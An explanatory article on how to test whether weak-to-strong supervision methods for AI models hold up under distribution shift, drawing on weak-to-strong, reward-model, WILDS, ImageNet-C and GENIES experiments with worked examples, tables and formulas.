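# How to test whether an AI supervision method holds up under distribution shift

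## What supervision under distribution shift means

Supervision in machine learning means training a model on judgements about examples. Someone marks which scans show a tumour, or which of two answers is better, and the model learns to reproduce such judgements on new examples. These judgements, or labels, are often imperfect, and a supervision method is a procedure for training on them anyway. It covers how to collect labels, how far to trust each one, and what to do when the model's prediction differs from the label. Researchers mostly develop these methods on data from a single distribution, meaning one population of examples with its own mix of cases and labels. Distribution shift is a change in that population, such as when the examples come from another hospital, another period or another set of annotators. A method that worked on the old data may fail on the new data.

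*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) mentions a radiologist who is used to a certain type of imaging and may misread scans from a different machine. Suppose this radiologist learned on scans from machine A, with biopsies to show which shadows were tumours. The hospital then buys machine B, the radiologist labels a few thousand of its scans, and engineers train an AI system on those labels. The radiologist is the supervisor and the AI system is the student. The scans from A, which trained the supervisor, are the source data. The scans from B that the radiologist labelled are the tuning data, and the scans on which the engineers test the finished system are the target data. To score that test, the engineers need gold labels, which are labels treated as correct for scoring, such as biopsy results. If they used the radiologist's labels instead,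 the test could miss errors that the student learned from the radiologist. For example, if machine B produces a speck that looks like a calcification, the radiologist may mislabel it every time and the student may learn to do the same, and the test would count the student's mistake as correct.

Changes of machine matter in practice. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports that when the New South Wales breast screening service made this change, the number of women called back for further tests after a first screening rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000. Nearly all of the rise was false positives. The rate fell slightly at later screenings, so the overall rate hardly changed. These are raw before-and-after rates, and unfamiliarity with the new images is only one possible explanation. The evidence for AI models is more direct. *Assessing the generalisation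 of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* found that models trained on one manufacturer's images did significantly better on that manufacturer's images than on others'. A large test does not always catch the problem in advance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system had been tested retrospectively on 115,973 mammograms, yet a trial deployment at 12 sites still revealed a shift that required a new decision threshold.

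Developers of language models face the radiologist's problem on a larger scale. They steer their models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works well where raters can tell good behaviour from bad. But if an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can fully check that the code is safe or does what was requested. People can therefore label some tasks reliably, but the model will be used on others. A developer may train only on the tasks that people can judge and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Or people may label the hard cases as best they can, and the developer hopes that the model turns out better than its labels. Both approaches depend on generalization,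 meaning how the model behaves on inputs for which nobody gave it a good label. Only a test can show how it behaves there, and the test needs gold labels for the same tasks that people struggle to label.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, got round this by moving the whole problem down a level. A small language model took the place of the fallible human, a large one took the place of the system that outstrips its overseers, and the tasks were ones whose answers people already had. This is weak-to-strong training, and most later tests of supervision methods under shift are variations on it. It has three steps:

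1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels. (Pretraining is the general training on a large body of data that comes first; fine-tuning adapts the result to a task.) This small model is the supervisor, and its score on the test is the weak baseline. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student, and it gets no gold labels.
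3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. This gold-label reference model gives an estimate of what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

The result is usually a single fraction, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student performs only as well as its supervisor and 1 if it performs as well as the reference model.

Training pushes a student model to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues argue that the student can still outperform the supervisor because a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks. The supervisor's labels therefore only have to indicate which task is wanted, rather than teach it, and rather poor labels may be enough for that.

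The team ran the three steps with models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. They used three kinds of task: 22 language data sets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions; chess puzzles, in which the model had to predict the best move; and reward modelling for ChatGPT.

A reward model is the component of RLHF that stands in for the human rater. Its training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a rater preferred and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The reward model gives every response a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores becomes a probability through the Bradley–Terry formula, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set out in its usual form:

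$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred responses get high probabilities. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. In full RLHF, developers then train an assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. Burns and colleagues skipped that step and measured only the reward model's accuracy. Their large model learned from preferences supplied by the small one.

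Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the margins varied widely between tasks. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Recovery improved further with a simple addition to the training objective, a "confidence loss" that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's short account of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), puts the resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

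Results on chess puzzles were weaker. Recovery could exceed 40% of the performance gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the smallest supervisors. The appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that in some cases a large model trained by a much weaker one played the puzzles worse than the same large model with no puzzle training. Reward modelling had the worst results overall, with recovery of roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%, and the confidence loss did not fix this. This is a concern because reward modelling is the one task of the three that developers use to align their models. Results on one kind of task were a poor guide to results on another, even without a distribution shift.

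Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment differs from people supervising systems more capable than themselves, either of which could make the results look too good.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and the supervision of future models imitation saliency. A future model that has read vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human errors, so it may easily reproduce them. Large models have had no comparable exposure to small models' errors, and in the experiments larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. When the supervisor's answer was added to every question to make copying easy, the gains nearly vanished. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002 with plain training, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks, and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared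 with about 0.8. A related experiment kept label accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistake. The student was far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors were easy to predict.

Under distribution shift, a supervisor sees unfamiliar data and is likely to make more mistakes. It may also make different kinds of mistakes, such as the radiologist's error with the recurring speck, so two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students.

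The other difference is pretraining leakage. The large models' pretraining text probably included examples of people doing many of the tasks, or similar ones, well. A superhuman ability might have no such examples and so be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for students built on DINO, a family of vision models pretrained without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the best student 64.2%, and the matching reference model 74.9%. So a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the task done, but it does seem to need some kind of pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on hundreds of intermediate versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and the gains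 emerged in a fairly sharp transition as pretraining went on. If a student's gain depends on what it learned in pretraining, we would expect a smaller gain on target data that pretraining covered badly.

The team also took the source, tuning and target data for each task from the same distribution, an assumption that Jeon and colleagues point out. For the language tasks, the team cut each data set in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They halved the preference data too. For chess, they drew 50,000 random puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test, all from one collection. In the radiologist example, this would mean that every scan came from machine A. The supervisors lacked ability, but neither they nor the students faced unfamiliar kinds of data.

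### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A data set is in-distribution (ID) for a model if it comes from the same distribution as that model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Both terms are relative to the training data, so the same data set can be ID for one model and OOD for another.

Distribution shift can affect the inputs, the labels, or both. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) describes the data as pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$ drawn from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$. A new X-ray machine or a different patient population can change that distribution, and so can a different way of labelling. The data sets in that study came from different institutions, where different clinicians or labelling software produced the labels.

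Le and colleagues train students on each of three collections of preference pairs meant to measure helpfulness: Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Held-out pairs from the training collection are in-distribution (ID), and pairs from the other two are out-of-distribution (OOD), so the same HelpSteer3 test pairs are ID for one student and OOD for another. The choice of test set can change whether a student beats its supervisor. One student with eight billion parameters learned from a smaller supervisor's labels on HelpSteer3, using a training method designed to transfer. It beat that supervisor by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, but fell 2.61 points behind on Anthropic Helpful.

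In weak-to-strong training the bare word "OOD" is ambiguous, because supervisor and student have different training data. Scans from machine B are OOD for the radiologist, who learned on A, and ID for a student that learned on B. Published tests put the shift in different places:

| Test | Source and tuning data | Tuning and target data |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | same distribution | same distribution |
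| Jeon and colleagues, OOD tests | different | same distribution |
| Le and colleagues, OOD tests | same distribution | different |

Jeon and colleagues study whether a student can learn from a supervisor that labels data unfamiliar to the supervisor. In the work of Le and colleagues, the supervisor labels familiar data, and the question is whether the student can later handle data unfamiliar to the student. A method could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, so "works out of distribution" means little unless one specifies which model faces the shift and which data the new data differ from.

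Even a clearly described OOD score does not establish whether a method will work on other tasks or models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent weak-to-strong methods for chat preferences and tested the methods on held-out ID and OOD pairs. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best result two of the researchers had achieved by hand. The team then tried two methods on mathematics and coding, and one failed on coding. When they tried a top-performing method on a production model, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

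To show that a supervision method is robust, one needs at least the scores of the method and a plain alternative on both ID and OOD data, measured against gold labels, and evidence that the shift made the task harder for the model being tested. A high OOD score alone is not enough, because the student may have been good at the task before it saw any labels, or the target data may have been easy. The method may also raise scores everywhere but lose as much under the shift as plain training does.

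## Stating what has shifted and checking that it has

A claim that a supervision method is "robust to distribution shift" can mean at least four things, depending on which of three distributions differ: those of the source data ($P_{\text{src}}$), the tuning data ($P_{\text{tuning}}$) and the target data ($P_{\text{target}}$).

| Claim | Source and tuning data | Tuning and target data |
|---|---|---|
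| Unfamiliar labelling: the method works when the supervisor labels data unlike its own training data | $P_{\text{src}} \neq P_{\text{tuning}}$ | $P_{\text{tuning}} = P_{\text{target}}$ |
| Unfamiliar testing: the student copes with data unlike its training data | $P_{\text{src}} = P_{\text{tuning}}$ | $P_{\text{tuning}} \neq P_{\text{target}}$ |
| Easy to hard: labels on easy tasks are enough for hard ones | $P_{\text{src}} = P_{\text{tuning}}$ | $P_{\text{tuning}} = P(x,y \mid \text{easy})$, $P_{\text{target}} = P(x,y \mid \text{hard})$ |
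| Reward optimization: a reward model stays accurate while an assistant trains against it | $P_{\text{src}} = P_{\text{tuning}}$ | $P_{\text{tuning}}$ has responses from the original assistant, $P_{\text{target}}$ from the optimized one |

In this notation, easy to hard is a special case of unfamiliar testing. It has its own row because the labels may all be correct and because the test examples are ones that people find difficult to label. In the reward optimization row, the reward model is the student and the raters are its supervisors. The target data do not exist until someone runs the optimization, which moves the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

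Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another. Suppose five radiologists who learned on machine A label scans from machine B, and a method learns to give more weight to the labels of those who are most accurate on the new images. The method can use differences in the radiologists' accuracy, since Jeon and colleagues found that the accuracy of 20 supervisor models varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. It might well produce a good student for machine B. If the same radiologists instead label scans from A, where all five are reliable, and the student is used on B, the method has no such differences to use. If the student has come to rely on a grain that only A's images have, reweighting correct labels won't help. Varying the texture of the training images might help, but that would do little for a student trained on wrong labels.

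The other two claims need their own evidence. A student that works on machine B may still miss small tumours if all its labels came from large ones. A reward model could rank responses from three unfamiliar assistants correctly and still fail under optimization, because nobody trained those assistants to score highly on it.

### What can change in the data

Once the tester knows which data sets differ, the next step is to state how they differ. The standard types of shift come from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) defines covariate shift as a change in the input distribution $p(x)$ that leaves $p(y \mid x)$ the same, and label shift as a change in the class proportions $p(y)$ that leaves $p(x \mid y)$ the same. The remaining type is a change in the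 labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$ itself, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls outcome shift.

An invented clinic has 1,000 scans, and the only visible feature of each is whether it has a speck. The student labels every scan with a speck as showing a tumour and every other scan as healthy.

| | Scans with a speck | Tumours among them | Scans without | Tumours among them | Student's accuracy |
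|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 92% |
| Inputs change | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 30 (5%) | 89% |
| Class proportions change | 350 | 320 (91%) | 650 | 80 (12%) | 89% |
| Labelling rule changes | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 84% |

When the inputs change, specks become more common, but a scan with a speck is as likely as before to show a tumour. When the class proportions change, the number of tumours doubles from 200 to 400, but 80% of tumours and 5% of healthy scans still have a speck. Both changes produce the same accuracy, so the size of a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it. The share of tumours among scans with a speck also rises from 80% to 91% in the third row, because tumours are more common. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ therefore does not prove that the definition of a tumour has changed.

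In the last row, the images are the same, but the clinic now counts only invasive cancers, and half of the tumours with a speck were not invasive. The student's score falls eight points because of 80 scans that it classifies exactly as it was trained to. Whether this is a failure depends on which definition the student was supposed to follow. If nothing in its input indicates the new definition, sticking to the old one is correct, and a low score is not evidence of fragility.

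Preference tests can change the labelling rule as well as the inputs. In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues took source data from preferences about helpfulness, and tuning and target data from preferences about harmlessness. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's car. A supervisor that has learned helpfulness may prefer clear instructions, which the harmlessness label would mark as an error. If a student follows the harmlessness labels where the two rules disagree, it probably learned the new rule in pretraining, since its supervisor was trained on labels that favour the opposite answer. That may be a useful result, but it is different from coping with unfamiliar inputs under a fixed rule. To test the latter, a tester can either keep the raters' instructions the same in both data sets, or state the rule in the prompt and train the supervisor on both rules.

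The supervisor's rule can change even if the gold labels don't, as when the radiologist reads a harmless speck on machine B as a calcification. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this supervision drift in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. It means that the relation between inputs and weak labels differs between contexts $c$ and $c'$, so that $P(y \mid x,c) \neq P(y \mid x,c')$. They tried to show it with gene-silencing experiments, in which a model predicted an indirect measure of each RNA molecule's response from the molecule's abundance. The rank correlation between prediction and label was 0.442 within one cell line on day 2 and 0.399 when the model had trained on another cell line, but 0.008 when the test data came from day 7.

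The concept is useful, but this evidence for it is weak. The label was the day-7 response minus the day-2 response, so some of its correlation with day-2 abundance may come from the subtraction itself. When Shoeibi and colleagues rebuilt the labels from a separate set of molecules, the correlation fell to 0.205 within the cell line and turned negative (−0.205) across cell lines.

### Measuring the shift

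Jeon and colleagues measure a shift mainly by how much worse a model does after it. The expected loss $R(f)$ is the average penalty for the errors of a model $f$, and the measure is its rise from source to tuning data:

$$\Delta R(f) = R_{\text{tuning}}(f) - R_{\text{src}}(f), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\right]$$

If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the error rate, and $\Delta R$ is 3, 3 and 8 percentage points for the three shifts in the table.

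This number depends on the model as well as the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses a simple setting in which inputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_X^2$, the true label is $\theta x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and the model predicts $\phi x$. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss works out as

$$R = (\theta-\phi)^2(\mu^2+\sigma_X^2)+\sigma_Y^2.$$

Suppose $\theta = 2$, both variances are 1, and the mean of the inputs moves from 0 to 3. A model with $\phi = 2$ has a loss of 1 before and after, so $\Delta R$ is zero. For a model with $\phi = 1.5$, the loss rises from 1.25 to 3.5. The same input shift raises the loss only for the model with the wrong slope, so anyone reporting $\Delta R$ should name the model. For unfamiliar labelling, that model is the supervisor. For the other three claims, it is the student, and the relevant difference is $R_{\text{target}}(f)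 - R_{\text{tuning}}(f)$.

A bigger problem is that $\Delta R$ also rises when the new data are simply harder. In the row of the table where only the inputs change, the student already gives the best answer possible from knowing only whether a scan has a speck, so further training could not improve it. Its error rate still rises from 8% to 11%, because scans with a speck are harder to classify and there are now more of them.

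In the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues, for example, the supervisor, AlexNet, labelled artificially degraded photographs. The gold-label reference model was a stronger network trained on photographs with the same degradation.

| Photographs | AlexNet's accuracy | Accuracy of the gold-label reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 56.3% | 64.0% |
| Low contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% |

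Glass blur seems to be a more severe shift than low contrast, although AlexNet lost about as much on both (46 and 47 points). The reference model lost 33 points on glass-blurred photographs but only 12 on low-contrast ones. Low-contrast photographs evidently keep most of the information needed to classify them, though AlexNet could not use it, while blur seems to destroy much more of it. The 33-point loss may overstate how much blur destroys, because only the reference model's final layer was trained on glass-blurred photographs.

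The other kind of measure ignores the model's errors and compares the data directly. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two examples. Rabanser and colleagues use $k(x,\tilde{x}) = e^{-\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 for distant ones, and set $\sigma$ to the median distance between examples. With $m$ source examples $x_i$ and $n$ tuning examples $x'_j$, the estimate is

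$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j).$$

This estimate is the average similarity within the source data, plus that within the tuning data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose the source examples are the numbers 0 and 1 and the tuning examples are 2 and 3. The median distance is 1.5, and the estimate is 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.70. To test whether such a value could be due to chance, one shuffles which examples count as source and which as tuning, recomputes the estimate many times, and checks how often the result is at least as large as the original. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) explains that the method relies on "characteristic" kernels, which can distinguish any two different distributions.

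MMD loses power on high-dimensional data such as images. In tests on two datasets of small images with simulated shifts, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by running the images through a trained classifier and comparing its outputs. They also tried a method that is easier to interpret, in which a second classifier is trained to tell source from target examples and tested on held-out ones. If it does reliably better than chance, the distributions differ.

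Either test, run on the inputs alone, can miss a shift that matters or flag one that doesn't. In the clinic, the new definition of a tumour doesn't change the images, so the true MMD is exactly zero even though the student loses eight points. If machine B prints a logo in the corner of each scan, a classifier will tell the machines apart perfectly, though the logo may not affect any diagnosis. Rabanser and colleagues call shifts benign or malignant depending on whether they damage predictions. As a rough check, they suggest getting correct labels for the examples that look most typical of the new data and scoring the model on those.

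### Separating shift from difficulty

With enough gold labels from both distributions, one can split the rise in loss into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this for a change from training data $P$ to target data $Q$. They construct a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Writing $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ under each labelling rule, they get

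$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed labelling rule}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.$$

For the clinic's new definition of a tumour, the middle term accounts for all eight points. If only the inputs change, the middle term is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. A large middle term would mean that similar people have different chances of being employed in the two states, and fixing that probably requires new labels from Maryland.

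The last term still combines two effects, however. A model may do badly on unseen inputs because it never trained on them or because they would be hard for any model. Training a model on those inputs separates the two effects.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built this idea into a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year. Their out-of-distribution score always comes from a model trained on the training distribution and tested on the test distribution. What varies is the in-distribution score that they compare it with:

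| Comparison | Training data for the in-distribution score | Test data for the in-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | training distribution | training distribution |
| Test-to-test | test distribution | test distribution |
| Mixed-to-test | a mixture of both, with the total size unchanged | test distribution |

Train-to-train is the easiest and most common comparison because it needs only one model. But that model's two scores come from different test data, so the gap between them includes any difference in difficulty. Test-to-test removes that problem by keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data. For a fair comparison, it needs about as many labelled examples from the test distribution as the original training set had. None of the ten data sets has that many, so Koh and colleagues used mixed-to-test wherever they could. Mixed-to-test tends to understate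 how much the shift lowers performance, because the comparison model has to fit both distributions.

Their wheat data set shows how much the choice matters. The task is to draw a box around every head of wheat in photographs of fields, and the score is accuracy averaged over photo sessions. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1 on new photographs from the same sessions and 51.2 on fields in North America and Australia, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart.

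For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved half of the photographs from each test session into the training set, removed an equal number of European ones, and tested on the remaining test photographs. The new model scored 63.3 on these and the original model scored 49.6, so the shift accounts for roughly 13.7 points, about half of the apparent gap. The standard deviations over three training runs were 1.7 and 1.9 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The other half of the gap is mostly due to harder photographs, though a model with more training data from the test regions might have recovered some of it.

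The average also conceals large differences between sessions:

| Test session | Trained on Europe only | Trained on the mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (Terraref 1) | 17.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 |
| Kansas (KSU 3) | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 |
| Canada (Usask 1) | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 |

The Arizona photographs were hard for both models, and the shift lowered performance most on them. The Canadian photographs came from a continent that was absent from the European model's training data, but this made almost no difference to its performance. Good results on the Canadian session alone would therefore not have been evidence that a supervision method was robust.

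Train-to-train can also hide a shift completely. In a separate experiment, Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, so the change of category seemed to make almost no difference. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same test. The first model's loss of nearly eight points had been masked because clothing reviews are easier.

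Applying this to weak-to-strong training requires retraining the right model. For unfamiliar labelling, one should train a second supervisor of the same size on gold labels for the tuning data and compare the two supervisors on that data. For unfamiliar testing and easy to hard, one should compare two models of the student's size, one trained on gold labels for the tuning data and the other on gold labels for the target data. Using gold labels for both keeps the supervisor's mistakes out of the comparison. For reward optimization, the second reward model should learn from fresh preferences between the optimized assistant's responses.

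### Writing the claim down

It is best to record all this before running the method, when nobody knows which description of the shift would make the result look best. The right-hand column shows the record for the hospital example, with a small model replacing the radiologist. The five-point threshold is only an illustration; a real one should exceed the variation between seeds.

| To record | Example |
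|---|---|
| Claim | Unfamiliar labelling |
| Source, tuning and target data | Scans from machine A; scans from machine B; scans of other patients from machine B |
| Model that faces the shift | The supervisor |
| What changes | The inputs: image texture and contrast |
| What stays the same | The share of tumours and the definition of a tumour |
| Gold labels | Biopsy results, under one definition for both machines |
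| Check that the data differ | A classifier tells held-out A scans from B scans more often than chance allows |
| Check that the shift does harm | On the target data, the supervisor trained on A scores at least 5 points below an equally large one trained on as many gold-labelled B scans, averaged over five seeds |
| Result that would count against the claim | The method's lead over plain weak-to-strong training disappears when the supervisor comes from machine A |

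If the supervisor trained on A falls short by less than five points, the two machines are too similar for this test, and the experimenter should find other data before trying any method on them.

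## Choosing test tasks for image and text supervision

Collecting data with a suitable shift is expensive, so most experimenters use public data sets in which someone has already found or made one. The choice of data set matters because a method that works on blurred photographs may fail on photographs from a new camera, and some well-known tests have become too easy for models trained on much of the internet.

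### Images

The easiest way to shift images is to corrupt them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each corruption has five levels of severity. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the gold labels stay correct, and an experimenter can compare results on the same photographs before and after corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four more for further experiments, so a developer can tune a method on those four and keep the 15 for the final test.

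The photographs in ImageNet-C are corrupted to imitate bad weather and faults in the camera or image file. Its scores are easy to misread because a classifier that makes fewer errors on clean photographs will also make fewer on corrupted ones, even if corruption adds just as many errors. ResNet-50, for example, made on average 77% as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted photographs, but its error rate on clean ones was also much lower (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much corruption raised the error rate, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

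Robustness to corruption may also not carry over to the shifts that models meet in use. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method made models more robust on a standard image data set but consistently less robust on satellite images. Three of the image sets in their WILDS benchmark cover a change of camera, hospital and year:

| Data set | Task | What is new in the test data | Score | ID | OOD |
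|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in lymph node tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | Classify buildings and land use from satellite images | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The iWildCam photographs come from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The training set covers 243 of them and the test set 48 others. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals, so a model can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular species. On the new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, so a model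 can keep most of its accuracy while failing to recognize the rare species that ecologists most want to find.

Even 48 cameras are a small sample. On a separate group of 32 unfamiliar cameras, accuracy was nine points lower than on the test cameras, while macro F1 was six points higher. Reporting both scores is therefore worthwhile, as is checking whether a gain comes from many cameras or only a few.

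Camelyon17 has tissue images from five Dutch hospitals, with three used for training, one for validation and one for testing. The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. This shift lowers accuracy. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. But all 85,054 test images come from those ten slides at one hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its images looked the most distinctive. A method that does well there may have learned only to ignore differences in staining.

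The results also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs. If a method and its baseline each had three runs with that much variation, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.2 points, so a five-point gain could easily be luck. Ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points.

In FMoW, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. This split simulates a model that stays in use while towns grow and change. The score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst, out of five world regions, so it mixes the effect of time with differences between regions. Koh and colleagues found that the gap between regions appeared only when they tested on later years. A method could raise this score by improving on African images alone, so anyone interested in the effect of time should report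 all five regions.

These three data sets suit the claim of unfamiliar testing without changes. To test unfamiliar labelling, one has to divide the new data into tuning and target data, keeping related images together. Cameras in the wild take photographs in bursts, and a tissue slide yields thousands of similar patches, so a random split would put near-copies of the tuning images into the target data.

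### Text

In Amazon-WILDS, a model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews. The training reviews come from 5,008 people and the test reviews from others, as when a product reaches new users. Reviewers differ in how they write and how they rate. One reviewer gave five stars to "decent shoes" whose colour "fades very quickly", which someone else might have given three. So the labelling rule can change along with the inputs, and a model that sees only the text cannot account for how generously a new reviewer rates.

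The published gap for this data set is between typical and difficult reviewers, not between familiar and new ones. Koh and colleagues score each reviewer separately and report the tenth percentile, meaning the accuracy that 90% of reviewers exceed. It was 53.8%, 18 points below the average of 71.9%, and the low scores were similar whether or not the reviewers were new. Some of the gap would exist even if all reviewers were equally easy. If a model had a 72% chance of being right on every review and each person had written 50, the tenth percentile would be about 64% by luck alone. A method that raises this score may be useful, but not necessarily because it copes with a shift.

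Another option is to move to a different country's examination. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, and the English version of MedQA contains questions in the style of the United States licensing examination. This shift represents a supervisor or student working in another medical system. MedQA questions are often longer because they describe a whole case, and the two countries differ in which diseases are common and sometimes in which treatment is standard. If a supervisor trained on MedMCQA does badly on MedQA, the cause could be unfamiliar medicine, longer questions or harder ones. Training an equally large supervisor on gold-labelled MedQA questions would show how much of the loss is due to difficulty. Examination questions also circulate online with their answers, so a large student may have read some of them.

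Constructed shifts give more control. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses in a preference data set or translated them into French or Spanish. The meaning should stay the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the supervision method depends on wording. But the rewriting model may also change the meaning. For example, if it corrects an error in a rejected response, the original preference label may no longer be right. A sample of the rewritten pairs therefore needs checking by hand.

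### The GENIES shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built the broadest early collection of such tests for text, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They wanted to know whether a reward model trained on instructions people can check would also correctly judge responses to instructions people can't check. Nobody can measure that directly, so they built 69 shifts between tasks with known answers as analogies for it. The model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. They generated many of the examples with ChatGPT, and most of their results are for the early 2023 language model LLaMA-30B.

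Some of the shifts, called "extreme", were simply large changes in skill, difficulty, language, context, response quality or the task's similarity to internet text. LLaMA-30B did surprisingly well on them. After tuning on Python programming problems, it judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy.

The "probing" shifts test for specific misunderstandings of what the model was supposed to learn. In one, the instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question, so a correct answer was disobedient. The model that had learned from Python problems chose the obedient response only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 59%. In another test, the prompt offered a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction. A LLaMA-30B model tuned on general instructions and examination questions often preferred the disobedient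 response. These models had evidently learned something other than "prefer the response that follows the instruction", such as a preference for what a helpful or knowledgeable person would write. On the extreme shifts, both rules usually lead to the same choice.

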